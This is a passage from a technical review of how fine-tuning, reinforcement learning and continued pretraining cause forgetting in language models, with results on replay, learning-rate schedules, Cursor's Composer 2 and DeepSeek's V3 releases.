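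Their clearest example is Qwen 2.5 7B learning to use tools. A supervised run with a lower learning rate and smaller batches scored 1.03 points lower on the new task than the run a developer would normally pick, but 9.27 points higher on tests of earlier abilities. They also returned to the general-knowledge task on which Chen and colleagues' Llama model had lost 38.5 points, and found that with different settings, supervised fine-tuning matched reinforcement learning on the new task and caused essentially no forgetting.

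Most of their experiments compare supervised fine-tuning with an on-policy method called self-distillation fine-tuning. The model writes its own answer to a prompt, and a second copy that can see a worked example supplies the target probabilities for each token. The researchers tuned both methods for the sum of the new-task gain and the change in earlier abilities, and got these results in percentage points:

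| New task | Supervised: gained | Supervised: lost elsewhere | Self-distillation: gained | Self-distillation: lost elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 34.6 | 1.4 | 37.0 | 3.2 |
| Tool use | 28.5 | 2.7 | 28.5 | 2.1 |
| US bar exam questions | 23.3 | 9.9 | 26.7 | 5.4 |

Supervised fine-tuning and self-distillation did about equally well on chemistry and tool use, but self-distillation was clearly better on the bar exam. With losses elsewhere limited to 3 points, self-distillation gained 18.5 points on the bar exam and supervised fine-tuning gained 7.3. Self-distillation also worked over a wider range of learning rates, although it too caused heavy forgetting at the highest ones.

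Joshi and colleagues found that most of the damage was on tests where the model has to write something, such as code, a mathematical solution, a refusal or a reply that meets set constraints. Scores on multiple-choice tests held up much better. Nothing the researchers tracked during training predicted the damage. The loss on the new task and the distance the weights had moved looked much the same in harmful and harmless runs. Testing old abilities does detect the damage, and three tests, covering general knowledge, mathematics and refusals, led to the same choice of settings as testing all nine categories.

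### Forgetting within reinforcement learning

A second study from November 2026, *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* by Shen, Milani and colleagues, shows that on-policy training can damage skills even when the task never changes. The set of problems a model learns from changes as it improves. Under GRPO, a problem that the model always solves contributes no gradient. Updates from other problems still change the shared weights, and the model can forget how to solve the earlier problem.

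To isolate the effect of this shift, the researchers saved the successful answers from reinforcement learning runs and used them for supervised fine-tuning of fresh copies of the starting model. One copy was trained on the answers in their original order and another on the same answers shuffled, so only the order differed. They measured forgetting as the average gap between a model's best success rate on each problem so far and its current rate. If a model once solved a puzzle in 80% of attempts and now solves it in 50%, the gap for that puzzle is 30 points. The original order caused more forgetting in all six combinations of model and task. The largest difference was in programming with Llama 3.2 3B, where forgetting was 12.4 points in the original order and 4.3 after shuffling.

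Replaying earlier successes during reinforcement learning reduced forgetting. For Qwen3-8B-Base on mathematics, forgetting fell from 17.5 points to 4.5, and the success rate on a single attempt rose from 34.4% to 41.3%. On puzzles where letters stand for digits, ordinary reinforcement learning stalled at 31.8%, while replay reached 58.6%. The model without replay had stopped producing correct answers to some problems it used to solve, so it had no successes on them left to reinforce. A KL penalty towards the starting model was less reliable, since it can't protect a skill that the starting model never had.

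Shen and colleagues measured how much a model forgot problems from the domain it was training on, while the earlier comparisons measured damage to unrelated abilities. Their results rule out the idea that on-policy data prevents forgetting in general, but they don't contradict the finding that reinforcement learning does less damage to unrelated abilities.

### How much of the on-policy explanation survives

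On-policy training still looks safer than supervised fine-tuning when a developer doesn't tune training to preserve old abilities, and the bar exam results suggest it has a real advantage on some harder tasks. Smaller steps don't fully explain the advantage, because reinforcement learning still forgot less when Shenfeld and colleagues tried overlapping ranges of learning rates for both methods. But Joshi and colleagues' results make it hard to argue that off-policy data is the main cause of forgetting, because a well-chosen learning rate removed most of the damage on two of their three tasks while the data stayed the same. KL divergence, which summarises how much a model's answers have changed, is best treated as a rough indicator of harm, since runs that change the answers more tend to do more harm, with exceptions.

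None of these studies trained a model on raw text. Chen and colleagues conclude that a model's own outputs are safer to learn from than content on the internet, which goes beyond their experiments. It is still a reasonable guess, because raw text is entirely off-policy and a web page or news article looks very little like a chat model's usual reply. If training does more damage when the data is less like the model's own outputs, continued pretraining should be among the riskier kinds of training.

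It is less clear whether KL divergence would predict the damage from continued pretraining. Shenfeld and colleagues measured it on the new task's prompts, but continued pretraining uses raw documents, which have no prompts. A developer could measure how far the model's predictions have moved on similar documents, but a run might change those predictions a great deal while barely changing how the model behaves in conversations, which is the behaviour at risk.

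The raw-text experiments in the previous section fit both explanations, because a lower learning rate limited the damage in small runs and on-policy distillation repaired much of it in another experiment. Gentle training settings and on-policy data probably both help, but nobody has separated their effects for raw text. Interference clearly occurs with raw text too, because training updates the same shared weights with the same gradient step whatever the text.

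### Does reinforcement learning spare most of the weights?

Another explanation is that reinforcement learning does less damage because it leaves most of the weights unchanged. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared public models before and after reinforcement learning or preference training. About 5% to 30% of the weights had changed. In DeepSeek-R1-Zero, 86% of the weights were the same after more than 8,000 training steps. Supervised fine-tuning had changed 85% to 94% of the weights in the models they examined.

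The changed weights were spread throughout the network. When the researchers repeated two training runs and updated only those weights, they got nearly the same models, with slightly higher average test scores. They suggested that few weights changed because the training answers were close to the model's own, and that changing fewer weights might help preserve old abilities.

Later work traced much of the sparsity to rounding. Developers usually store these models in bfloat16, a number format that keeps only two or three significant digits. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) explains that the format loses any change smaller than about 1/256 of a weight's size. For a weight of 0.02, that is about 0.00008. Reinforcement learning often uses a learning rate near 0.000001, so a single step would typically move the weight by about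 a hundredth of that amount and leave the stored value unchanged. Training software can keep a more precise copy in which these small changes add up. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) reports that nearly all the weights in the precise copy can change while about 99% of the bfloat16 values stay the same from one transfer to the next.

The difference between the methods remains when researchers account for the number format. Using a measure designed for bfloat16, *The Path Not Taken* (2025) found that 36% to 92% of weights stayed the same after reinforcement learning, compared with 0.6% to 18.8% after supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning most likely makes smaller changes to most weights, many of them too small for bfloat16 to record. Developers have to keep its learning rate low because training otherwise becomes unstable.

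Sparsity doesn't seem to protect old skills. When Shenfeld and colleagues repeated their reinforcement learning in a more precise numerical format, the sparsity disappeared but the models performed identically. The size of the weight changes also predicted forgetting poorly. In the toy experiment, three measures of size had an R² between 0.34 and 0.58, against 0.96 for KL divergence. Some models forgot nothing after large weight changes, while others forgot after small ones. This is consistent with the formula for interference, in which a large change in a flat direction can do less harm than a small change in a steep direction.

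### Longer pretraining can make a model more fragile

How steep those directions are depends partly on the model's pretraining. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) instruction-tuned checkpoints saved during the pretraining of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion weights. The base model improved steadily as pretraining went on, but the instruction-tuned versions did not. The version tuned from the checkpoint at 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3% lower on AlpacaEval, and about 2% lower on several tests of reasoning and knowledge, than the version tuned from the checkpoint at 2.3 trillion. Its performance was about the same as that of a version tuned from the checkpoint at 1.5 trillion. The researchers call this catastrophic overtraining.

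They didn't see the effect in a 7-billion-weight OLMo model at up to 3 trillion tokens. That model had trained on roughly 430 tokens per weight, compared with about 3,000 for the smaller one, so it may not have reached the turning point. If the turning point depends on this ratio, the largest current models are far from it. The biggest K2-Horizon model had trained on about 40 tokens per weight by the end of its first stage.

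The public checkpoints came from different points in one run, so they also differed in learning rate. To remove that complication, Springer and colleagues pretrained small models of 15 to 90 million weights from scratch, on 4 to 128 billion tokens, and added random noise of a fixed size to the weights. The longer a model had trained, the more this noise raised its loss on web text. The benefit of extra pretraining outweighed this growing sensitivity at first, but not later. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate produced the same pattern. Choosing the best learning rate for each new task removed the problem in only some cases, and a rate low enough to protect the old knowledge could leave the model worse at the new task.

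A mathematical model in the same paper suggests why. It describes a simple network that learns the patterns in its data one at a time, strongest first. Learning a pattern of strength $\sigma$ lowers the loss by $\sigma^2$. Noise can then disturb that pattern as well, which adds $2d\gamma^2\sigma$ to the loss, where $d$ is the width of the network and $\gamma$ the size of the noise. The net change is about

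$$(2d\gamma^2 - \sigma)\,\sigma$$

Suppose $2d\gamma^2$ equals 1. Learning a pattern of strength 3 then lowers the loss by 6, even after noise is added. Learning a pattern of strength 0.5 raises it by 0.25, because the noise adds more loss than the pattern removes. Late in pretraining, only weak patterns remain to be learned, so further training lowers the network's loss when there is no noise but raises it when noise is added.

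Continued pretraining might also make a model more sensitive to post-training, which would be a further disadvantage for a developer who has to repeat the post-training afterwards. But the experiments extended the original pretraining of small models and didn't test adding new text to a large model already in use.

### Pretraining for later changes

Several groups have tried to make models less fragile by changing how they pretrain them. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, targeted the curvature of the loss. They used a method called sharpness-aware minimization, which tries to lower the highest loss within a small distance of the current weights:

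$$\min_\theta \; \max_{\|\epsilon\| \leq \rho} L(\theta + \epsilon)$$

The software first finds a small change $\epsilon$ to the weights that increases the loss, then computes the gradient at the changed weights. This favours weights surrounded by others that also give a low loss, so a later change in almost any direction does less harm. The standard version needs two gradient calculations per step, so pretraining takes considerably more computation.

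For OLMo 2 1B, the method reduced forgetting by 35% after post-training on Tülu 3's data and a set of mathematics problems. It also reduced the performance loss by 40% when the researchers compressed the weights to 4 bits each. Compression changes the weights without teaching the model anything, so this is good evidence that curvature matters separately from the choice of training data. Watts and colleagues also found that the peak learning rate with the worst pretraining loss gave a better balance between learning and forgetting later.

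A remedy that takes less computation is to skip the usual lowering of the learning rate at the end of pretraining. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Yano, Kiyono and colleagues, 2026) compared a constant rate with several schedules that lower it, using models of 1 and 8 billion weights. Before fine-tuning, the 8-billion-weight model trained at a constant rate scored 0.8 points below the best alternative. After fine-tuning, it scored 1.1 points above. The smaller model went from 1.7 points below to 0.3 above. The measurements suggest that lowering the rate leaves a model at a sharper minimum of the training loss, where it performs better but is more easily harmed by changes to its weights. The gains are small, and the study measured performance after one round of fine-tuning, not how much the model forgot.

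In *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) mixed some of the data intended for post-training, such as instructions or text about music, into the pretraining of models with 135 million and 1 billion weights. They then post-trained the models on that data and fine-tuned them on something else, such as chemistry. In the smaller models, early exposure to the music data made almost no difference to the loss on that data straight after post-training, but after the chemistry training, the models with early exposure had kept more of what they had learned about music.

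Exposing a model to data during pretraining doesn't replace post-training on that data. When Feng and colleagues kept the total amount of music data fixed but moved more of it into pretraining, the model was worse at music immediately after post-training but better at retaining it later. They measured only the loss, so their results don't show how much difference a user would notice.

These remedies can make a developer's next model easier to update, but they can't help a model already in use, because its pretraining has determined how much a given change to its weights will damage what it has learned.

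## When is continued pretraining used, and how is it done?

Developers continue pretraining when they want a model to learn more than they can practically put into example answers. They may want it to learn from a large body of text it hasn't seen, work in a language or specialist field it barely knows, or handle longer documents. They may also want a stronger base for reinforcement learning. Post-training can partly meet each of these needs, so the choice depends on how far it would fall short.

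### Teaching new facts

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested whether supervised fine-tuning is a good way to teach facts. They asked PaLM 2-S, a Google base model, each question in ten prompts and collected 17 answers to each prompt. If all 170 answers were wrong, they classed the fact as unknown to the model. They then fine-tuned the model on mixtures of known and unknown facts and tested it on other questions.

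The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. As it learned them, it also gave more wrong answers to the test questions. A simple formula fitted the results well (R² = 0.86):

$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,k - 8.3\,u$$

Here $k$ is the share of all training examples that were known facts the model had learned to answer, and $u$ is the corresponding share for unknown facts. Suppose half of the examples are unknown. If the model has learned 90% of the known examples and 10% of the unknown ones, $k$ is 0.45, $u$ is 0.05 and accuracy is 39.8%. Once it has learned all the examples, accuracy falls to 36.4%.

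The damage was worst when every training example was unknown to the model. After 50 passes through the data, the model correctly answered only 55.8% of the questions it had originally got right in every prompt. When training stopped at the best point, usually after 5 to 10 passes, it still answered 95.6% of them correctly. Stopping early therefore prevents most of the damage, but by then the model has learned few of the new facts.

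Later work reduced this trade-off. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, fine-tuned Qwen and Llama models on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts. The smallest model learned about 95% of the new facts, but its accuracy on known facts left out of the training fell from a peak of 93% to 78%. They then trained the model on only known facts in a first pass, saved a copy, and added a penalty for moving away from that copy in later training. With the penalty, the model learned almost as many new facts, and its accuracy fell by about 2 points.

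The model seems to forget because similar names interfere with each other. After it learned that Bergadena, an invented city, is in Greece, it made mistakes about real cities such as Milan. When the researchers replaced the invented names with random codes, the model forgot almost nothing, even after learning a million new facts.

These results weaken the claim that only continued pretraining can add facts. Fine-tuning can teach them too, and neither study compared it with training on documents, which changes the same weights and could cause similar interference. The stronger argument for continued pretraining is that it can use documents as they are, which makes far more training data available. DeepSeek continued pretraining DeepSeek-V2 on 6 trillion tokens to make a coding model, about 18 times the number of tokens used for supervised fine-tuning of the largest K2-Horizon model.

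### When to look facts up instead

It is often better to let an assistant look facts up than to train them into the model. The assistant can search the web or a document collection before it answers. This suits facts that change often, such as a railway timetable, because staff can correct a document in minutes, whereas correcting the weights takes another training run. Searching is also better when readers need to check the source, or when only some users may see a document.

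Training makes more sense than retrieval for knowledge that nearly every answer uses, such as the grammar of a language or the vocabulary of a profession. A model can't look up every word, and it needs some knowledge of a subject to write a useful search query.

A model can either learn many programming facts in training or look them up during a task. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes FreshBench, a test with questions about facts that an earlier Composer model had to find by reading a library's source code or searching the web to finish a task. A model that already knows these facts doesn't have to look them up, but Composer 2 still has search tools for what it doesn't know.

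### New languages, specialist fields and longer documents

Basque makes up only 0.035% of Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages that many developers use for pretraining. Fine-tuning a model to chat in Basque would have to teach it much of the language from a limited set of answers. Raw Basque text is easier to get in large amounts and shows the model how people use the language in many settings.

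Extra training before fine-tuning helps most when the subject is unlike ordinary web text. Liu and colleagues added different kinds of data to the later part of pretraining in models with up to 1 billion weights, then fine-tuned them all the same way. In the largest model, adding code lowered the loss on Python programming from 2.17 to 1.89, and adding mathematics lowered the loss on school mathematics problems from 0.94 to 0.85. No mixture, even the one that contained instructions, lowered the loss on LIMA's general chat examples by more than 0.006. Loss is a poor measure of tone, but these results give little reason to expect such a stage to improve ordinary conversation.

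Longer documents are a problem for both pretraining and fine-tuning. Singhal, Jennings and colleagues (2026), in *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training*, explain that developers usually pretrain on stretches of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens because longer ones need more computation. A whole software project can contain hundreds of thousands of tokens. Fine-tuning data is mostly synthetic chats, which give a model little practice at connecting a line of code with a definition 50,000 tokens earlier. A developer could fine-tune on many more long examples, but Singhal and colleagues found that very long fine-tuning stages can reduce what a model later gains from reinforcement learning. According to Tu and colleagues, handling longer documents may also require changes to the model's architecture.

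### A stronger base for reinforcement learning

A model learns nothing from reinforcement learning on problems it always fails, so a developer can first continue pretraining so that the model solves them at least occasionally. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) reports that a base model's pass@k helps predict whether reinforcement learning will work.

*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) tested this on tasks of controlled difficulty. Reinforcement learning extended a model's abilities on tasks slightly harder than those in pretraining, but added nothing on tasks that pretraining had already covered or on much harder ones. With the same total computation, mid-training followed by reinforcement learning beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8% on the hardest unfamiliar tasks.

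The extra data doesn't have to contain new knowledge. *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (2026) describes teaching a model to use several problem-solving strategies by training it on data it generated itself. After reinforcement learning, its average pass@64 was 48.1%, compared with 44.2% without the extra stage. The gain probably came from having more strategies to reinforce.

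Singhal and colleagues at NVIDIA tried mid-training on a larger scale. They trained versions of a 30-billion-weight Nemotron model on up to 500 billion extra tokens, then fine-tuned each on the same 100 billion tokens. The table shows the percentage of tasks each version solved on three tests of repairing real software.

| Mid-training tokens | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Multilingual | SWE-bench Pro |
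|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.7 | 55.8 | 32.0 |
| 100 billion | 64.1 | 57.4 | 34.9 |
| 300 billion | 63.5 | 62.0 | 36.3 |
| 500 billion | 64.5 | 62.8 | 35.5 |

Most of the extra data was natural text from software projects, including complete projects and proposed changes with the discussion around them. Only 10% was records of models using tools to carry out tasks, but these records, the part of the mixture most like post-training data, seem to have produced most of the improvement. In an earlier run of 100 billion tokens, the full mixture raised the first two scores by 3.8 and 3.7 points, while a mixture without the records raised them by 0.8 and 1.2. The model without mid-training received much less training in total, so comparing it with the mid-trained model doesn't establish that mid-training was the best use of the computation.

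### Starting from the right checkpoint

Developers usually start from a base checkpoint, raise the learning rate and then lower it again, replay some earlier data during the run, and post-train the result.

A developer who skips the first step and starts from a finished chat model usually has to repair its instruction-following afterwards.

The best base checkpoint may be one saved before the learning rate fell at the end of pretraining. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (Kotha and Liang, 2026) compared two ways of training small models on a limited amount of specialist data. The first lowered the learning rate, then raised it again for the specialist data. The second used a single schedule and introduced the specialist data just as the rate began to fall. To match the second method, the first would have needed 2.8 times as much instruction data, 6.4 times as much mathematics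 or 9.9 times as much code. DeepSeek started its coding model from such a checkpoint, but outside developers often can't, because many companies publish only the final weights. Kotha and Liang ask these companies to release the earlier checkpoint too.

### Raising the learning rate and lowering it again

By the end of pretraining, the learning rate is often a tenth of its peak. In *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models*, Ibrahim, Thérien and colleagues (2024) studied how developers should set it for continued pretraining. They pretrained models on 300 billion tokens from the Pile, a mostly English text collection. They then trained them on either 300 billion tokens from SlimPajama, a newer English collection, or 200 billion tokens of German web pages.

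They raised the rate over the first 1% of the new run, which researchers call re-warming, and then lowered it along a curve:

$$\eta_t = \eta_{\min} + \frac{\eta_{\max} - \eta_{\min}}{2}\left(1 + \cos(\pi s)\right)$$

Here $s$ is the fraction of the lowering phase completed. With a peak of 0.0003 and a minimum of 0.00003, the rate is 0.000165 halfway through.

When the researchers left the learning rate at its minimum, the model forgot the least but learned German least well. The model learned more of the new data when they raised the rate and then lowered it than when they raised it and kept it high. A higher peak rate increased both learning and forgetting, so the developer has to balance the two.

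The length of the re-warming phase hardly mattered. A run that went straight to the peak learning rate had a brief spike in its loss, but after 50 billion tokens its loss was about the same as that of the other runs.

### Replaying earlier data

Raising the learning rate makes replay more important. Ibrahim and colleagues compared replay shares from 0.5% to 50% while holding the total number of tokens fixed, so each replayed token took the place of a new one. The table shows the German results for a model with 405 million weights.

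| Training | Loss on English | Loss on German | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| German with no replay | 3.56 | 1.11 | 2.34 |
| German with 1% replay | 2.83 | 1.12 | 1.97 |
| German with 5% replay | 2.57 | 1.12 | 1.85 |
| German with 25% replay | 2.33 | 1.16 | 1.75 |
| German with 50% replay | 2.24 | 1.22 | 1.73 |
| New model trained on both | 2.26 | 1.25 | 1.75 |

Before the German training, the model's loss on English was 2.17, which means it gave the correct next English token a probability of about 11% (geometric mean). After the training, that probability was 3% without replay and 10% with 25% replay. The replayed English made the model only slightly worse at German.

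The last row compares continued pretraining with retraining from scratch. With 25% replay, continued pretraining reached the same average loss as a new model trained on all 500 billion tokens. Because the first model already existed, the update needed only 200 billion tokens, 40% as many.

The change from one English collection to the other was easier. With 5% replay, continued pretraining gave an average loss of 2.37, compared with 2.35 for retraining from scratch. In the same test on a model with about 10 billion weights, the losses were 1.89 and 1.87. At both sizes, continued pretraining used half as many tokens as retraining from scratch.

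This is good evidence that developers can add a large body of text to a base model without retraining it from scratch. But the models were small by current standards, and the researchers didn't turn them into assistants. Scores on most of the German tests were close to chance, so the evidence for German is mainly the loss. Training on one kind of text after another gave poor results, so a developer with several new collections should mix them.

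### Newer findings on replay

Replay can also help a model learn the new material. Kotha and Liang trained models with 150 million weights on 4 million tokens of specialist data, using fresh general web text as replay. In their mid-training runs, the right amount of replay helped as much as having 1.5 times as much code, 1.9 times as much mathematics or 2.1 times as much instruction data. The benefit was greatest when the first stage had included none of the specialist data, and it disappeared when that stage had included most of it. When they continued pretraining Llama 3.1 8B on 200 million Basque tokens, replay raised its accuracy on a Basque reasoning test by 2%.

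Liu and colleagues also found that mixing in general text was better than switching completely to specialist text. After fine-tuning on Python, a model with 160 million weights had a loss of 2.13 if its mid-training data was 20% code, and 2.22 if it had switched to code alone. The model trained on the mixture also had a lower loss on general web text, 5.08 against 5.37. However, the mixed run introduced code much earlier, so the advantage may come partly from timing. In a separate test of timing, a mixture with 80% code worked best when it started early in pretraining, but did much worse than one with 10% code when it started late.

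*The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) also suggests that timing matters. Models trained on specialist data early in pretraining kept their advantage over those trained on it only in continued pretraining, whatever the replay share.

A fixed replay share spends as much training on knowledge that is safe as on knowledge that is fading. Thede, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Replay on Demand*, give every available document a score instead:

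$$\text{score}(x) = \begin{cases} \ell_{\text{now}}(x) - \ell_{\text{specialist}}(x) & \text{if } x \text{ is new} \\ \ell_{\text{now}}(x) - \ell_{\text{original}}(x) & \text{if } x \text{ is old} \end{cases}$$

Here $\ell$ is the loss per token, and the specialist is a copy of the model that has trained on the new data without protection against forgetting. Suppose the model's loss on an old news article has risen from 2.0 to 2.3, so the article's score is 0.3. On a new legal document, the model's loss is 1.8 and the specialist's is 1.6, so the document's score is 0.2. The software would pick the news article first. Every old document scores zero at the start, so replay begins only as the model forgets.

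On legal text, a 12-billion-weight Nemotron model learned as much with this method as with 10% fixed replay, and its general loss rose 43% less. Its average score on multiple-choice tests fell by 4.9 points instead of 6.7. But the developer has to train the specialist first, and the software has to score two documents for every one it uses, so the method needs considerably more computation than fixed replay does for the same number of training tokens.

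Many developers don't have the original pretraining data. For Qwen models, Thede and colleagues substituted Nemotron's data, which still reduced forgetting, but their method's advantage over fixed replay was smaller on the multiple-choice tests. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) reports that text generated by the model itself can also replace the original data. The best results came from using that text to penalise changes in the model's predictions. Forgetting still depended on factors such as the model's size and the learning rates.

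The last step is post-training. Without it, the developer has a model like Evon before its fine-tuning, which was not yet an assistant.

### How Cursor trained Composer 2

Cursor released Composer 2 in March 2026. Its developers used continued pretraining to teach the model more about programming and reinforcement learning to train it to finish long tasks. They compared three open base models.

| Base model | FreshBench | Error in tracking edits (lower is better) | Total loss on Cursor's own code (lower is better) |
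|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 68.9% | 66 | 11.75 million |
| Kimi K2.5 | 83.2% | 86 | 13.81 million |
| GLM-5 | 79.2% | 92 | 14.11 million |

The second test measures how accurately a model can reconstruct a file after a long series of edits. Cursor chose Kimi K2.5, which has just over a trillion weights, for its overall results and because it ran efficiently on the company's systems. Cursor ignored tests of complete programming tasks because reinforcement learning can so greatly change how well a model does on them.

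Cursor then continued pretraining the model on data that was mostly code. It trained mostly on sequences of 32,000 tokens, then more briefly on sequences of 256,000, and then did a short round of supervised fine-tuning on coding tasks. The model's loss on Cursor's own code fell steadily throughout.

Cursor ran the reinforcement learning in simulations of real sessions in its editor, with the same tools the finished model would use. It never trained on the same prompt twice.

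Cursor adjusted the model's behaviour at this stage. It added rewards for coding style and communication, as well as penalties for habits such as writing a to-do list and leaving items unfinished. When the model began to put long passages of reasoning into code comments, or to use only the terminal, the developers could add another reward to correct it. They also penalised effort with the formula

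$$C(x) = \frac{(1 + kx)^{1-q} - 1}{k(1 - q)}$$

where $x$ combines the length of the model's work with its number of tool calls and turns, and $k$ and $q$ set the shape of the curve. If $k$ is 1 and $q$ is 2, raising $x$ from 0 to 1 adds 0.5 to the penalty, but raising it from 9 to 10 adds only 0.009. The model therefore has a strong reason to finish an easy task quickly and little reason to rush a hard one.

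| Model | CursorBench | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 36.0 | 65.1 | 47.3 |
| Composer 1.5 | 44.2 | 65.9 | 47.9 |
| Composer 2 | 61.3 | 73.7 | 61.7 |

Composer 2 improved most on CursorBench, which the company built from its own engineers' sessions. The improvement on SWE-bench Multilingual is less certain, because Kimi K2.5 scored 73.0 in its developer's own tests, almost the same as Composer 2. The scores also don't show how much of the improvement came from continued pretraining and how much from reinforcement learning.

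### Whether a lower loss predicts better results

Cursor tested whether continued pretraining improves the results of later training, using a smaller model, Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B. It gave three versions of the model small, medium and large amounts of continued pretraining, then gave each the same brief fine-tuning and the same reinforcement learning. The version with the lowest loss on Cursor's code before reinforcement learning earned the highest reward afterwards. In *A technical report on Composer 2*, Rush concludes that reducing pretraining loss improves the later results, though three versions of one model are weak evidence for such a general rule.

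A larger study, *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026), supports it. The researchers trained chess-playing models with 5 million to 1 billion weights, first on human games, then on examples of reasoning about positions, and finally with reinforcement learning on puzzles. Across 36 combinations of pretraining and reinforcement learning, a lower loss on human games predicted a higher success rate on the puzzles for a given amount of reinforcement learning.

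Longer pretraining also made reinforcement learning more productive. Over the range they tested, the success rate $R$ followed

$$R(C) = R_{\text{ref}} + B\,(\log_{10} C - \log_{10} C_{\text{ref}})$$

where $C$ is the computation spent on reinforcement learning and $R_{\text{ref}}$ is the success rate at a reference amount, $C_{\text{ref}}$. The slope $B$ rose with the number of pretraining tokens. If $B$ is 4 points for one model and 6 for another that trained longer, then 100 times as much reinforcement learning adds 8 points to the first and 12 to the second. (These slopes are invented.) A 1-billion-weight language model trained on mathematical text showed the same pattern.

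Other experiments found exceptions. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026), some models with a lower pretraining loss did worse after fine-tuning. Singhal and colleagues found that loss on code and on records of agents' work didn't track post-training results closely enough to guide their choice of recipe. Cursor's choice of base model is also an exception of a kind, since it chose Kimi K2.5 even though DeepSeek V3.2 had a clearly lower loss on Cursor's code.

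The difference may lie in what the researchers varied. Cursor gave one model different amounts of the same training, and Shen and colleagues kept the kind of data the same. Singhal and colleagues were choosing between recipes, and models trained with different recipes can reach a similar loss while learning different things. A falling loss is therefore a reasonable sign that a run is working, but a poor way to choose between data mixtures or base models. Singhal and colleagues instead gave each candidate the same short fine-tuning run of 33 billion tokens and tested the result. The gains from this short run persisted after full fine-tuning, although one grew from 0.8 points to 3.8.

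## Why is the result a new variant and not an update?

An update replaces a model in its existing role and makes limited changes to it. A variant is a separate model that shares its ancestry, as Composer 2 does with Kimi K2.5. The case for calling a further-pretrained model a variant goes like this:

1. Developers normally start continued pretraining from the base model, before any post-training.
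2. They then have to train the assistant's tone, refusals and chat habits again, even if they only wanted to add some text.
3. The new round of post-training starts from different weights, and often uses newer data and rewards as well, so it may produce a different assistant.
4. Test results from the old assistant are therefore weak evidence about the new one, and prompts or add-on weights that customers fitted to the old one may stop working.

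Suppose a bank finds that an assistant declines to recommend particular shares in 98% of test conversations. The developer then trains the base model on another year of news and post-trains it again. The new assistant might still decline 98% of the time, or only 85%, or it might start refusing to explain what a share is. The bank has to repeat its tests to find out. Instruction residuals and distillation can restore much of the old behaviour with little compute, but the bank would still have to test the result.

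Most of this argument also applies when a developer reruns post-training on an unchanged base model, as OpenAI appears to have done for GPT-4o before it had to restore the previous version. If continued pretraining adds a problem of its own, the added text should make the new assistant less predictable than rerunning post-training alone would. DeepSeek's releases allow a rough comparison of the two methods.

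### DeepSeek-V3 and its successors

All the models in this table descend from one pretraining run.

| Release | New pretraining text | Post-training |
|---|---|---|
| V3 (December 2024) | 14.8 trillion tokens | First round |
| V3-0324 (March 2025) | None | New |
| V3.1 (August 2025) | 839 billion tokens | New |
| V3.1-Terminus (September 2025) | Apparently none | Revised |
| V3.2-Exp (September 2025) | 946 billion tokens | Same strategy as Terminus |

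V3-0324 is the clearest example of a post-training update. According to DeepSeek's Chinese release note, which the blog 苏米客 reposted, V3-0324 uses the same base model as V3 and changes only the post-training. DeepSeek told programmers they could keep using its API exactly as before. GitHub (2025) began offering the new version to its customers on 8 April and said it would retire the original three days later.

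For V3.1, DeepSeek went back to the V3 base checkpoint. It trained on 630 billion tokens to extend the model's input length to 32,000 tokens, then on 209 billion more to extend it to 128,000, and post-trained the result. The two stages together used 5.7% as many tokens as the original 14.8 trillion. V3 had gone through shorter versions of both stages, with roughly 63 billion tokens each.

DeepSeek used V3.1 as an update, although it should count as a variant by the four-step argument. TechNode (2025) reports that the company told users it had upgraded its online model and that they could call the API as before. According to DeepSeek's release note, the two existing API names now both led to V3.1, with one for answering directly and the other for reasoning first. V3.1 therefore took over from both V3-0324 and R1, the company's separate reasoning model.

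People who ran the weights on their own computers had to correct software that built prompts in V3's format, because V3.1's format puts a new marker at the start of a direct answer. DeepSeek added the marker because it combined two modes in one model, and a developer could make the same change through post-training alone.

The evidence on V3.1-Terminus is less direct. DeepSeek lists V3.1's base model as the base for Terminus and says the release fixes problems users had reported, such as answers that mixed Chinese and English. It doesn't explicitly say that only the post-training changed. NVIDIA's *deepseek-v3.1-terminus* (2025) calls the model an "updated checkpoint" and lists the training data as undisclosed. A post-training update is still by far the most likely explanation.

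DeepSeek has kept releasing models in this way. OpenRouter, which sells access to many companies' models, describes the 2026 release V4 Flash 0731 as a "re-post-trained revision". It also offers a model name that always points to the newest V4 Flash. A customer who uses that name accepts every new release in advance as an update, however DeepSeek makes it.

### When a large amount of new text changes little

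V3.2-Exp is the best available test of whether repeating post-training produces a similar assistant. According to *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), DeepSeek wanted to process long documents with less computation. A standard model compares each token with all the earlier ones. In V3.2-Exp, a small component selects 2,048 earlier tokens for each token, and the model compares it with only those.

DeepSeek trained this component on 2.1 billion tokens while the rest of the model stayed fixed. It then trained all the weights on 943.7 billion tokens, more than it had added for V3.1, and applied the same post-training strategy as for Terminus. V3.2-Exp and Terminus got similar benchmark scores and similar ratings on Chatbot Arena, where people choose between answers from two unnamed models. V3.2-Exp scored four points higher on an outside test of long documents.

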